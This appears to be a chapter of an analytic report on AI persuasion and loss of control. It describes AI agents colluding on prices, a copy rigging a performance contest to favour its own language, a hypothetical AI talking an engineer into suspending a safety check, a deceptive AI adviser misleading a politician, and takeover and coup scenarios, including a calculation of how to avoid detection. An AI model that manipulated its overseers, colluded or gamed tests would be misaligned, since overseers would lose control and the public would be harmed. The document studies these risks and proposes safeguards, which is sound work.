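Lean can definitively check whether an agent's proof is correct. Most of the other successes also had a clear test. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The test was whether it could build the Linux operating system, and it did. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that more than 1,000 agents produced a working prototype of an operating system in eight days. Understanding AI cites research from Microsoft and Berkeley in which teams of agents helped most on long tasks where they could check their progress along the way. The fantasy game, by contrast, had no automatic test for whether it was fun.

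An AI system can count the clicks, signatures and donations that its persuasion produces within minutes, but changes in opinion are harder to measure. Suppose one script moves people one point more than another on a scale of 0 to 100, and people's responses typically vary by about 25 points. The system would need to survey roughly 10,000 people for each script to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. A popular assistant quickly has that many conversations, but its users don't rate their political opinions before and after each one, so it would have to guess any change in opinion from what they typed.

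Such guesses can be useful. In the British experiments, an AI trained on earlier conversations could pick out more persuasive replies, but its training data came from people who had rated their opinions for the researchers. Lasting changes take months to observe, and a country holds a national election only every few years, when many other things also affect the result.

A group of agents would therefore find it much easier to learn how to hold attention than how to change a country's politics. It might become extremely good at holding attention and treat that as progress toward political change. The mathematical projects are strong evidence that copies can divide up work when success is clearly defined, but much weaker evidence that they could run a political campaign, where even experienced human strategists disagree about what worked.

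### Swarms of fake citizens

Some influence depends more on coordination than on argument. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in 2026, warns about groups of AI agents that pose as separate people. It defines a malicious swarm as one that has lasting identities and memories, works towards shared objectives while varying its tone and content, adapts to people's reactions, needs little human oversight and can operate on several platforms.

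Forty fake members of a forum for allotment gardeners could give good advice about tomatoes for a year before a few of them mention, in different words and for different reasons, that they no longer trust the electoral commission. Even if none of them makes much of a case, a real member who would have dismissed one stranger's argument may conclude that sensible people are losing faith in elections. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people update their opinions based more on what others seem to think than on evidence, so an invented consensus can be persuasive. The chatbot experiments did not test this, because each participant talked to only one speaker.

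When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human staff, which AI could overcome. They may be right, but the figures would be the same if most people had not been interested, and more posts would not change that. Their article presents the harm to democracy as conditional, and most of it describes what swarms could do rather than what anyone has observed them doing.

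A swarm of copies might also be detected because its members make similar choices. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. Agents asked to write any short story they liked repeatedly used the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Accounts that shared such habits would eventually look odd. But giving each agent a different background and history should make its behaviour more varied, and Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to evade older detectors, which look for accounts that behave too much alike.

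Such a swarm would amplify human manipulation, since Schroeder and colleagues mostly imagine a person or government setting its objectives. But they also point to research on how groups of AI agents form norms, which complicates this. If agents do better when they use the same name for something, and each copies whatever name worked last time, the group can end up with a single name that nobody proposed as the standard. If enough agents later start using another name, the rest may suddenly switch too. Schroeder and colleagues warn that a group could abandon its designers' limits just as suddenly.

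An operator could lose control of a swarm like this without noticing. But sharing a habit is very different from sharing a goal. Agents that have all drifted into using the same slogan may not be trying to achieve anything with it, and they might drop it as easily as they adopted it.

### Whether rival AIs would check one another

Even a perfectly united set of copies would have competitors. American and Chinese companies sell rival systems, and neither government would want the other's assistant advising its voters. Many people find this reassuring because, if one system began to manipulate the public, its competitors could notice and would have a reason to expose it. No single AI would have to be trustworthy, just as a free press doesn't need every newspaper to be honest. This extends Hanson's argument about companies to AI systems with aims of their own.

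Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* that developers should build safety on limiting what each system can do and spreading work across many systems, instead of treating limits only as obstacles. Anderson makes the more modest recommendation that the AI monitoring a model always be a different model, ideally from a different family, because a copy might share the fault it was supposed to catch.

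A balance between rival AI systems would not necessarily favour the truth. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-intentioned swarms could cancel out malicious ones, because outrage and fear spread more easily than careful arguments, and an honest group cannot pose as dozens of unrelated people. Exposing manipulation is probably a better defence than counter-propaganda, since it does not require publishing as many posts as the manipulator.

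A more troubling reply is that rival AIs might gain more by making a deal than by fighting. Suppose two systems each have an even chance of winning a fight for control over something worth 100 units, and the fight would destroy 40 of them. Each can expect 30 units from fighting and 50 from splitting the prize. If the public would have kept part of the prize while they fought, the deal leaves the public worse off, and the two systems' calculation ignores that loss.

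AI agents have already struck bargains of this kind in a simulated market. Anthropic's researchers had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, the agents began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct means of communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching one another's public listings. Both forms of coordination would have made customers pay more.

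The agents that fought over the programming language sometimes settled the matter among themselves. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a performance contest and keep the winner's language. The copy working in a language called Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and gave up what their users had asked for, although the instructions were incompatible and some users had to be disappointed. In many of the other truces, the agents asked for a human to decide.

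All these bargains were between copies of Claude, which tend to reason alike. Systems from different companies might find it harder to predict or trust each other. As in a cartel, each member of a secret deal can also gain by betraying it. Competition authorities exploit this by offering leniency to the first company that confesses, and people could perhaps offer an AI something similar for exposing its partners. This would work only if the AI wanted what they offered and believed they would deliver it.

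A lasting agreement between AI systems would also have to survive their replacement. Companies release new models every few months, and a new model might have no reason to keep its predecessor's agreement. But the price experiment suggests that systems with the same interest may not need an explicit agreement. Newspapers that disagree on most issues may all oppose a tax on newsprint. Similarly, if lighter regulation of AI would benefit every assistant, or every company that owns one, a dozen rival assistants could all favour it without communicating.

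## Loss of control through persuading a few key people

An AI system trying to escape human control might not need to influence the public. A small number of people at the company that runs it decide what it can connect to, who checks its work and when to switch it off. If the AI could persuade enough of them, a society could lose control to a system that most of its members had never used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions this possibility among the harms of manipulation, since manipulative content could help AI systems evade oversight.

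### From social manipulation to independence

The best-known version of this scenario is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on the book, he lists six abilities that might help an AI take over the world: improving its own intelligence, planning, social manipulation, hacking, inventing technology and making money. Social manipulation would help it escape confinement, win support and steer people towards the actions it wanted. He calls an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so out-arguing every human debater would not be enough.

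In Bostrom's story, the AI improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people, pretends to be friendly while it prepares, and then carries out its plan openly. Persuasion matters most while it is preparing. Later versions change the details, but most of them share four steps:

1. The AI has a goal that its developers did not intend, and more power would help it achieve that goal.
2. It has access to people who control something it needs.
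3. Some of them help it, because it has convinced, paid, tricked or blackmailed them.
4. Their help gets it money, computers, robots or weapons, until it no longer has to persuade anyone.

Suppose an AI that looks after a company's computers has a hidden goal of this kind. It tells an engineer that a safety check is holding up urgent work, and she agrees to suspend the check for the weekend. By Monday the AI has achieved its goal. It only had to persuade her to make one small decision that seemed sensible at the time, without changing her politics or recruiting her to a cause.

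Each step needs its own evidence, because support for one step is easily mistaken for support for the whole chain. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make this point about all such scenarios in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* For the first step, incidents in 2026 showed that AI systems sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them, though the known cases involved narrow goals, such as completing a task.

The second step is the least controversial. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI connected to the internet is not really confined, because it could pay people for help or just ask. They make this argument in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the website for their 2025 book on AI takeover, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mention an AI model that unintentionally caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

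The last step is the most speculative, since it depends on technology that can replace human helpers. That replacement is also why the persuasion might not have to last. A commenter on the essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asks what an AI would do with its new power if it still needed people to keep the electricity on. Another commenter answers that it would convince everyone that AI was now safe, speed up robot production, and take over once the robots could run things.

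Yudkowsky and Soares admit that any exact prediction is likely to be wrong. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they describe their takeover story as one of many routes to the same outcome. This is a fair answer to objections about a single detail, but a weaker one to doubts about a step that all the routes share. If ten stories each begin with an AI hiding an ambitious goal, they aren't ten independent reasons to expect a takeover, because they all depend on that step.

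The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts a more basic assumption, that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. In his review of Bostrom's book, quoted in the reading group's notes, he points out that brains grew far more before humans appeared than afterwards, yet no earlier animal gained comparable power. Davis's objection is a reason not to assume that a very intelligent AI would be a brilliant manipulator, but it is weaker where researchers have measured persuasiveness directly.

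### The AI-box games

Years before Bostrom's book appeared, people proposed keeping a dangerous AI on an isolated computer, where it could only exchange text with a human gatekeeper. Yudkowsky thought it would persuade the gatekeeper to release it. When someone replied that no words could make him let it out, Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself.

The games usually last two hours. According to *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the gatekeeper has to keep talking the whole time, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper knowingly lets the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI does not count. The AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats, although threats within the story are allowed.

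Yudkowsky describes five games in *Shut up and do the impossible!*. He won the first two, in which the gatekeepers would get $10 and $20 if they refused. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he won one of the next three games. He has kept the conversations secret, partly so that nobody can read them and claim they would have acted differently, and says only that he used no clever trick.

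Five games are too few to estimate how often a gatekeeper gives in, and the players won't publish their arguments, so nobody else can study them. The results are still evidence against the belief that a person who has firmly decided to say no will always do so. The stakes may also matter, since the later gatekeepers seemed less certain than the earlier ones that they could resist, yet two of the three held out when they had serious money to lose.

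Other players have had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning once as gatekeeper and once as the AI. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. A commenter on that account says the most artificial rule is that the gatekeeper has to sit there and answer, when a real one who heard a plausible argument could sleep on it and ask some clever colleagues what they thought.

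Prisons offer a rough comparison. Few prisoners persuade their guards to release them, even though they have years to try and every reason to do so. However, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that crime bosses have run their empires from prison. A boss doesn't need a guard to release him if he can send messages to people outside who will act on them. Modern AI systems resemble the boss more than the player in the box, because companies connect them to the internet and to millions of users from the start.

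### How persuasive the AI would have to be

Superpersuasion need not mean the power to make anyone do anything, though people often hear it that way. A scale with several levels makes the disagreement easier to follow:

| Level | What the AI could get people to do |
|---|---|
| Below human | Some things, but fewer than a friend or a decent salesman could |
| Ordinary human | About as much as someone close to them, or the best salesman at a car dealership |
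| Charismatic leader | Devote their lives to a cause they would not have chosen |
| Hypnotic | Some things they would never normally do, or follow a leader whose appeal is different for each of millions of people |
| Total control | Anything their bodies are capable of |

The economist Bryan Caplan's objection applies to the top of this scale. He is confident that not even the most intelligent being in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. He is probably right, because to control someone's exact behaviour, an AI would have to work out the state of that person's brain from a conversation and then find words that produced one particular response. Behaviour, like the weather, may be too chaotic to predict so precisely, and a text conversation reveals only a little about the state of a brain.

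Having few ways to influence people can cancel out a large advantage in intelligence. Even the best chess program would lose to a mediocre player if it started with half its pieces. A chatbot has similar handicaps as a persuader. A car salesman can offer a test drive and an employer can offer a promotion, but a chatbot with no money and no body has only words. People can also end a conversation with a chatbot more easily than one with a parent.

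Some of these handicaps may lessen. AI systems can already produce speech, pictures and video, and an AI with access to money could pay people. Bribery and blackmail would count as superpersuasion under some definitions, and neither requires special eloquence. Caplan's objection does not apply to blackmail, such as an AI threatening to publish a minister's private messages.

Believers in superpersuasion reply more generally that a preacher, a union organiser and a salesman succeed with different people, so an AI that combined their strengths would be more persuasive than any of them. Suppose each of the three can win over 20 people in a group of 100. An AI that could imitate all three, and knew whom to approach in which style, would win over 60 people if the three succeed with entirely different people, but only 20 if they all succeed with the same unusually suggestible ones.

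Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Tailoring messages helped only a little in experiments, which suggests a good deal of overlap, at least for brief political arguments. The AI would also need to copy whatever made each person effective, which includes technique but also reputation, shared history and family ties. The experiments used strangers, so they didn't test the effect of those relationships or reputations. In *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues expected AI to keep getting more persuasive in the near future, but noted that some influential theories of communication predict hard psychological limits.

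The scenario does not require persuasion at the top of the scale, however. The engineer who suspended a safety check agreed to the kind of request that colleagues make every week. Ordinary human persuasion might be enough for each of several such requests, as long as nobody considered them together. Starting a mass movement would take at least a charismatic leader's ability, and no experiment with chatbots has tested for anything like that.

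### A trusted adviser

More recent versions of the scenario rely less on eloquence. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* describes a politician whose AI adviser has been right about many things. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI reports that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining the politician. A think tank's report and emails from constituents seem to confirm this, but the AI influenced both. When the politician asks for opposing evidence, the AI supplies the weakest it can find.

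The politician believes the lie because its source has a good record and controls most of what the politician reads, not because the lie is especially persuasive. The essay's author has run role-playing exercises based on *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, and thinks most participants underestimate how far this kind of manipulation could go. In the author's view, an AI would only have to get people to do slightly crazy things. The author does not expect it to convince them that one plus one is three.

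An objection in the comments is that politicians have always had unreliable advisers, such as generals who exaggerate threats and experts who tend to emphasise the dangers in their own field, and democracies have survived. The author replies that a human adviser reaches only a few decision-makers, who still do most of the thinking themselves. An AI could advise hundreds of them, summarise their documents and act as an intermediary between them and the people who disagree with it.

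The reply is convincing only if politicians hand over that much, and they may be starting to. According to the essay, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced in January 2026 that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. But a minister who reads a newspaper, phones an old friend and keeps a suspicious chief of staff has three sources that an AI assistant does not control. The scenario becomes more likely as those sources come to rely on the same AI.

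Officials can also act on false information from an AI that is not trying to persuade them of anything. Another comment under the essay describes how British police kept Israeli fans away from a football match, citing, among other evidence, an earlier team visit that an AI had invented. The mistake was discovered because outsiders could check whether the visit had taken place. A confidential judgement about a colleague's loyalty would be much harder to check.

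The same objector questions whether "persuasion" is the right word for this. If people defer to an AI because it is usually right, its influence comes from its competence, and skill at argument adds little. This affects how to measure the danger, because a model that debates badly could still be dangerous as an adviser. An institution could also be safe from a brilliant debater if it never lets one source decide anything important.

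### Dictators and their backers

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a superintelligent AI could take over a country by choosing human proxies and helping them to power, since humans such as Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler have already taken over countries. It responds to the objection that power works like an efficient market, in which any easy way to gain it soon disappears because other people notice and respond. A society, unlike a computer, does learn from being attacked, but these three men succeeded anyway.

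One objection is that even dictators never had complete control, because they depended on generals, officials and the economy. The essay replies that they had as much control as an AI would need. Stalin could order his subjects to build an atomic bomb, so a proxy with similar power could order people to build the factories and computers that would let the AI operate without human help. The AI would need the dictator only for the third step. This is a good reply, since a ruler can control factories without controlling people's minds.

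A harder objection is that dictators owed their success to luck and circumstance. Lenin spent years without success until a war gave him an opportunity. The essay argues that an AI could also wait for an opportunity, and could help to destabilise a country in the meantime. It adds that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years in advance, and that openly wanting power is much more common among dictators than among other people, so their intent must have contributed to their success.

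Purpose probably helped the dictators gain power, but that doesn't show that their success depended on skill. Every lottery winner chose to buy a ticket, yet winning takes no skill. To learn how much ability matters, we would have to compare the dictators with equally ambitious people who failed, most of whom have been forgotten.

The essay accepts that most would-be dictators fail, and suggests backing a whole portfolio of proxies and concentrating on those who make progress. Suppose each proxy has a 0.5 per cent chance of taking power. With 100 of them, all independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

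1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39 per cent

Real proxies' chances of success would not be independent. In a prosperous country in a quiet decade, all 100 might fail for the same reason, and in a crisis several might get close and then fight one another. According to the essay, AI itself is likely to cause the crisis, perhaps through mass unemployment. Such a crisis may happen, but it would also make people unusually suspicious of politicians with close ties to an AI.

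Proxies also have their own aims. In 1917 the German government helped Lenin return to Russia, hoping that he would take the country out of the war. He did, and then encouraged revolution in Germany. The conservatives who made Hitler chancellor in 1933 also expected to control him. An AI might watch its proxy more closely than these backers did, and according to the essay, modern surveillance should reduce such problems. But a new dictator with an army would have an obvious reason to get rid of the AI, the one adviser that knew how he came to power, unless he could no longer govern without it.

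### Persuading the head of an AI company

An AI may not need to manipulate a whole country if it can persuade a few key people. The essay suggests that it would start with the leaders of AI companies, who are likely to believe that AI will turn out well and, like anyone else, tend to think highly of what they have made. It notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI has publicly expressed interest in handing over his role as chief executive to an AI. Influence over such a company would give the AI access to almost a billion users and a way into software that runs nearly everywhere.

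Loss of control through persuading a few key people is the most plausible scenario in the essay, mainly because the AI could ask for things the company already wants. A chief executive who thinks the newest model is trustworthy will probably give it more computing power and freedom without any manipulation. It would be very hard to tell afterwards whether the model had persuaded him.

Other people can still block what a persuaded leader tries to do. A chief executive answers to a board, depends on staff who may object, and needs government permission for some actions. Any of them might question a sudden decision to cut the safety team's budget. The target of a failed attempt at persuasion may also report it.

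A simple model shows how much that risk matters. Suppose the AI approaches key people one at a time. Each approach has a 5 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance that the target realises what is happening and exposes it. Otherwise nothing happens and the AI tries someone else. The chance that it succeeds before anyone exposes it is:

5/(5 + 10) ≈ 33 per cent

If the risk of exposure is only 1 per cent, the AI's overall chance of success rises to 5/(5 + 1), or about 83 per cent. If the risk stays at 10 per cent, doubling the AI's success rate from 5 to 10 per cent would raise its overall chance only to 50 per cent. The AI would therefore do better to become harder to detect than to become somewhat more persuasive. Defenders could respond by making it easy to report a strange request and hard for one person to grant it. A rule that two people must approve any change to a model's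 safeguards would do both.

This model is also the best answer to the argument that society adapts. Adaptation works well against a method that people notice and that its user has to repeat, but badly against one that succeeds the first time or looks like ordinary advice.

### Chatbots and delusions

Some people have developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, which is often called "AI psychosis" online. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* treats these cases as proof that AI can already "hack" people. It describes users who wrecked their lives because they came to believe they were historically important or intellectually special. The essay argues that if a chatbot can do this by accident, a superintelligence could gather a vast following on purpose.

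The cases do suggest that communication by text can have extreme effects on some people, which the experiments with brief conversations could not have detected. They also suggest that these effects don't require great intelligence, since flattery and endless patience may be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares give a milder example. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o partly to replace it with a model that flattered people less. Although GPT-4o had not been trying to recruit supporters, so many users demanded it back that some of the company's researchers were surprised.

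But ruining someone's life is very different from getting them to carry out a plan. Delusions tend to make people less reliable, and their friends and employers often notice. The essay says that the affected users act in the AI's interest, but an AI that echoes a user's fantasies need not have an interest of its own. It also says that these users are probably more mentally ill than average. Some might have become deluded without a chatbot, and a collection of striking cases can't show how many.

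A chatbot is also much more likely to gain followers somewhere in a large crowd than among a few chosen people. If one in every 100,000 of a chatbot's 500 million users became a devoted follower, it would have 5,000 followers. But if its plan depended on one of 200 particular officials and executives, and they were as susceptible as everyone else, the chance that even one of them was a follower would be about 0.2 per cent. More people will become susceptible as models improve, according to the essay, but this is a guess. One commenter on the essay has the impression that engineers and security experts, who would be the most useful helpers, are among the least likely to grow attached to an AI.

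An AI might still use its 5,000 followers to reach the 200. One follower could be married to an official, and a few hundred could write to a minister every week. This would be more like ordinary lobbying than hypnosis, and the AI would again have the problems of managing a large group of people with poor judgement.

### Losing control when no AI has a plan

People could also lose control because of persuasion tools that have no goals. Campaigns, churches, companies and political movements would use AI to keep their members loyal and recruit new ones. Followers would hear better answers to every doubt and find it harder to leave. Larger movements would have more data and money to improve their tools, so there might eventually be fewer movements, each more united and more hostile to the rest.

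In that world no AI has taken power, but people may have lost the ability to correct their mistakes. Suppose researchers find that a new kind of AI system is dangerous. A government can act on the warning only if enough people believe the researchers, and every movement with a reason to doubt them can now use AI to create doubt very effectively. Delay alone could matter, because the society might take five years to agree on something it needed to settle in one.

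Some of this is familiar, since people also used the printing press and radio to spread fanaticism. Defences may improve along with the tools, and if every side had equally good tools, the truth might have an advantage because it is easier to argue for. The studies of propaganda give the pessimists some support, since radio helped whoever controlled it whether or not its message was true. But the studies do not show that better tools would make things worse when many sides have them.

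*Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that AI can make the world around an institution more varied and unpredictable than the institution can cope with. This supports the general point that people can lose control without an AI gaining it. A town council that used to get 20 letters about a planning decision might get 20,000, all different and well argued, and have no idea which came from residents. The council could then no longer find out what the town wants, even though nobody had seized control of it.

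This variant fits the amplification claim much better than Bostrom's scenario does, because people choose the aims throughout, even though none of them chooses the result.

### Whether a powerful AI would make people powerless

Even an AI that gained great power by winning over the right people might leave everyone else with about as much power as before. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that most discussions skip the question of whether other people would lose power. He distinguishes power to do things from power over people. A scientist who cures a disease gains power to do things without anyone else losing any, while a kidnapper gains power over the victim by taking it from them.

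The usual argument for takeover is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power. This concerns the first kind of power, so it does not follow that people would lose power. To conclude that they would, one must show that the AI would also want power over people, or that it would gain or use its other power in ways that harmed them.

Bales describes three kinds of loss that people might suffer. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over them. Incapacitation means that they can no longer build decent lives, perhaps because AI has taken the resources they need. Disenfranchisement means that they no longer influence the direction of civilisation, even if they remain comfortable. A society whose leaders all followed an AI's advice could be disenfranchised while its citizens had good jobs and full shops. Bales also mentions a closely related case, in which AI systems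 steer civilisation indirectly by shaping what people want and believe. He does not count this as disenfranchisement, but thinks it raises similar issues.

The amount of harm would depend on the AI's goal. A system with a modest goal, such as giving good advice about one share purchase in the next minute, would have little reason to try to run the world, but one with the goal of making as much money as possible, forever, might treat every human decision as a possible obstacle.

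Power over people would also be useful to an AI only in a middle range of ability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system could not control people, and an extremely strong one might not need their work or be threatened by their resistance. An AI that could build its own factories would not need to persuade the engineer to help it, but it might still harm her by taking the land and energy she depends on.

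An AI in the middle range might do better by trading with people than by forcing them. People are likely to retaliate against force, and they would have other AI systems to help them. Countries often trade rather than fight for the same reason. If an AI paid its helpers well and kept its promises, they might not be victims. But a bargain that suits an AI and 50 well-paid engineers could still be terrible for people who had no part in it.

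Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if the AI has enormous ability and unlimited ambitions, and much weaker otherwise. He finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and leaves the question open. Sienicki and Sienicki add that disempowerment would be permanent only if people also lost every realistic way to restore their influence. Handing decisions to an AI does not make disempowerment permanent as long as people can still replace it.

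### How developers classify manipulation

Developers treat manipulation differently in their safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of the main risks in its framework. It removed persuasion in April 2025 and said it would handle the problem through its rules for users and models, including limits on political campaigning. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a result.

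Both companies thus treated manipulation mainly as something people do with a model, which is consistent with the claim that AI would only amplify human manipulation. Google DeepMind's framework has a separate heading for the danger that a model might undermine human control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists harmful manipulation separately from loss of control, although it mentions both large populations and important decision-makers as possible targets of manipulation.

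The division is reasonable for most purposes, but a model that manipulated its own supervisors would belong in both categories, and tests designed for one could easily miss it. Paying strangers to discuss a policy with a chatbot reveals little about whether an engineer would suspend a safety check for a model she has worked with for a year. A company could test this more directly by having a model ask employees, without warning, to waive a safeguard, and counting how many agreed and how many reported the request.

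## How power could concentrate without mass persuasion

An AI might need to win over only a few well-placed people to gain power, whereas a person has usually needed far more help. In March 1920 a paramilitary brigade marched into Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, chancellor of Germany. The army's leaders refused to fight the brigade, and the elected government fled. Kapp still lasted only four days. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike left Berlin without trams or electricity.

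Kapp needed enough clerks, bankers and electricians to do their jobs, whether or not most Germans thought he was right, and he could not get them to. Rulers can obtain cooperation through money or fear, but until now none has been able to rule without it. Soldiers can stop a ruler by refusing to shoot, officials by losing paperwork and workers by staying at home, even when they are too few to win a vote.

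### When machines do the work

Someone attempting Kapp's coup today might not need the clerks or the electricians. If software in the ministries carried out orders from the chancellor's office, a program at the central bank approved the payments, and power stations ran without staff, a general strike would achieve very little. He would still need soldiers, who would be the last people able to refuse him until drones and robots could replace them too.

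The experiments on persuasion offer limited reassurance about a ruler who can ignore public opinion. The effects mostly fade within a year, which is a serious obstacle only for someone who must win over a country.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), describes three ways advanced AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize power. In the first, a head of state or a general replaces staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Much of this could happen openly, because each replacement would save money and might well improve the service. If identical AI systems replaced an army's many thousands of soldiers, who can each decide that an order is wrong, that decision might be made only once, by the systems' designers during training.

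Second, the people who build an AI system could give it a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve its users while secretly serving its builders. An army or a ministry might test the system, find nothing wrong and put it to work. Testers would have the same problem with an AI that hid a goal of its own, but with a hidden loyalty at least one person knows the secret and could reveal it.

Third, a few people in a company or a government could have exclusive access to AI far stronger than anyone else's, which they could use for planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons. They might gain a decisive advantage before outsiders knew the system existed. Persuasion would help them, but it is only one of these uses.

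Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so all three mechanisms are predictions. The first has the best support, because many rulers have fallen when their own forces stopped obeying. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but their plot collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. The other two depend more on how capable AI becomes and how few people control it.

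### Rivals, robots and courts

A would-be dictator would have rivals with AI of their own. The leading companies were only months apart when Cotra wrote about them in 2026, and foreign governments would not welcome a neighbour with an unbeatable army. Such rivals are a bigger obstacle to dominating the world than to taking over one country, because foreign governments often deal with whoever holds the capital, and a lead of a few months is long compared with the few days that most coups take. Rivals inside the country probably matter more. If the army, the police and parliament each used AI from a different supplier, a plotter would have to control all three systems.

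The need for physical force is a better objection for now. A program cannot hold a bridge or arrest a judge, and the computers it runs on need electricity, repairs and guards. No country can yet replace its infantry with machines, but a plotter would not need to replace every soldier. Suppose that holding a capital takes 20,000 soldiers, and only 3,000 are willing to obey an illegal order. They would be too few on their own, but enough if drones and software let each of them do the work of seven.

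A court can declare an order illegal, but the ruling restrains power only if whoever receives the order refuses to carry it out. Replacing people with AI could strengthen this check by making refusal more reliable. Designers could train every military system to reject orders to arrest legislators or fire on protesters, and nobody could bribe such a system or threaten its family. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules requiring such refusals, along with audits for hidden loyalties, wider sharing of the most capable systems and several independent suppliers for critical government work.

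Such a rule protects people only while the ruler cannot retrain the system. It would also have to cover more than formal legality. In March 1933 the German parliament passed a law that let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, and a machine that checked only whether an order was formally legal would have obeyed Hitler from then on.

A plotter who replaced soldiers with machines would also be taking a risk, because those soldiers could have stopped the machines. If the AI had a goal of its own, the new dictator might be the only person left who could oppose it. A coup by a person could therefore lead to a loss of control to AI, and the ban on AI-assisted coups would help guard against both.

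### What AI has done for existing autocracies

Autocracies already use AI to watch and silence people, though they still employ a great many workers to help. In September 2025, a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a man who joked about the conversation in a private message to a colleague on the Chinese app WeChat. The message appeared on his computer but vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it.

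Facial recognition seems to reduce protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of unrest across China with government contracts for AI. It found that local unrest led the authorities to buy more facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases suppressed later unrest. The systems did not have to change anyone's opinion of the government. In Xinjiang, the authorities combine biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* reports that such surveillance has made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously.

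Democracies use such tools too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) points out that AI makes mass surveillance much cheaper and less labour-intensive, and that the practices it enables are spreading in the United States and Western Europe. The saving in labour matters because a government that needs fewer informers and censors depends on fewer people who might refuse.

It is less clear whether AI helps autocrats understand their people. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI might turn dictatorships' wish to gather all information and power in one place, long a weakness, into a decisive advantage. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argued the opposite. Officials whose careers depend on good figures will report them whether or not they are true, and citizens who fear punishment will keep quiet, so a system that learns from their data will learn what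 people pretend to think. An autocracy also has fewer critics to point out the error. AI may then give the ruler false information that looks precise.

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument by applying a real Chinese company's censorship model to 10 million posts from the social network Weibo (Farrell, 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*). Adding more censored posts hardly improved the model, because people had already learned not to write the things it needed to recognise, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it considerably. Yang concludes in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that more repression leaves less useful information for training AI.

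That last result weakens the argument somewhat, because a government can censor its own people and still learn from exiles and foreigners. Law thinks this helps only partly, since people in China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear abroad. He notes that human censors still decide ambiguous cases, and that it is unclear whether AI has made control cheaper. According to a Taiwanese estimate he cites, China spent about 1.33 trillion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1.19 trillion. Yang's experiment also predates the best current language models, which may be much better at understanding new puns.

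Finding the few people who will cause trouble is also difficult, because even an accurate system can flag far more innocent people than real opponents. Suppose a system is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, 100 of whom are organising against the government. It finds 99 of them, but also flags 9,999 people who have done nothing. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call the resulting choice the "calibration dilemma" in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. The government can set a low threshold for suspicion, which punishes many innocent people and makes enemies of them, or a high one, which misses real opponents.

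Their conclusion that no amount of computing can solve this is probably too strong. A second check with the same accuracy that made its mistakes independently would leave 98 real organisers and only about 100 innocent people under suspicion. Human analysts would struggle to look closely at 10,000 suspects, but AI agents might not. However, the second check would repeat many of the first one's mistakes if both learned from the same distorted records. A sufficiently brutal government also may not care how many innocent people it arrests.

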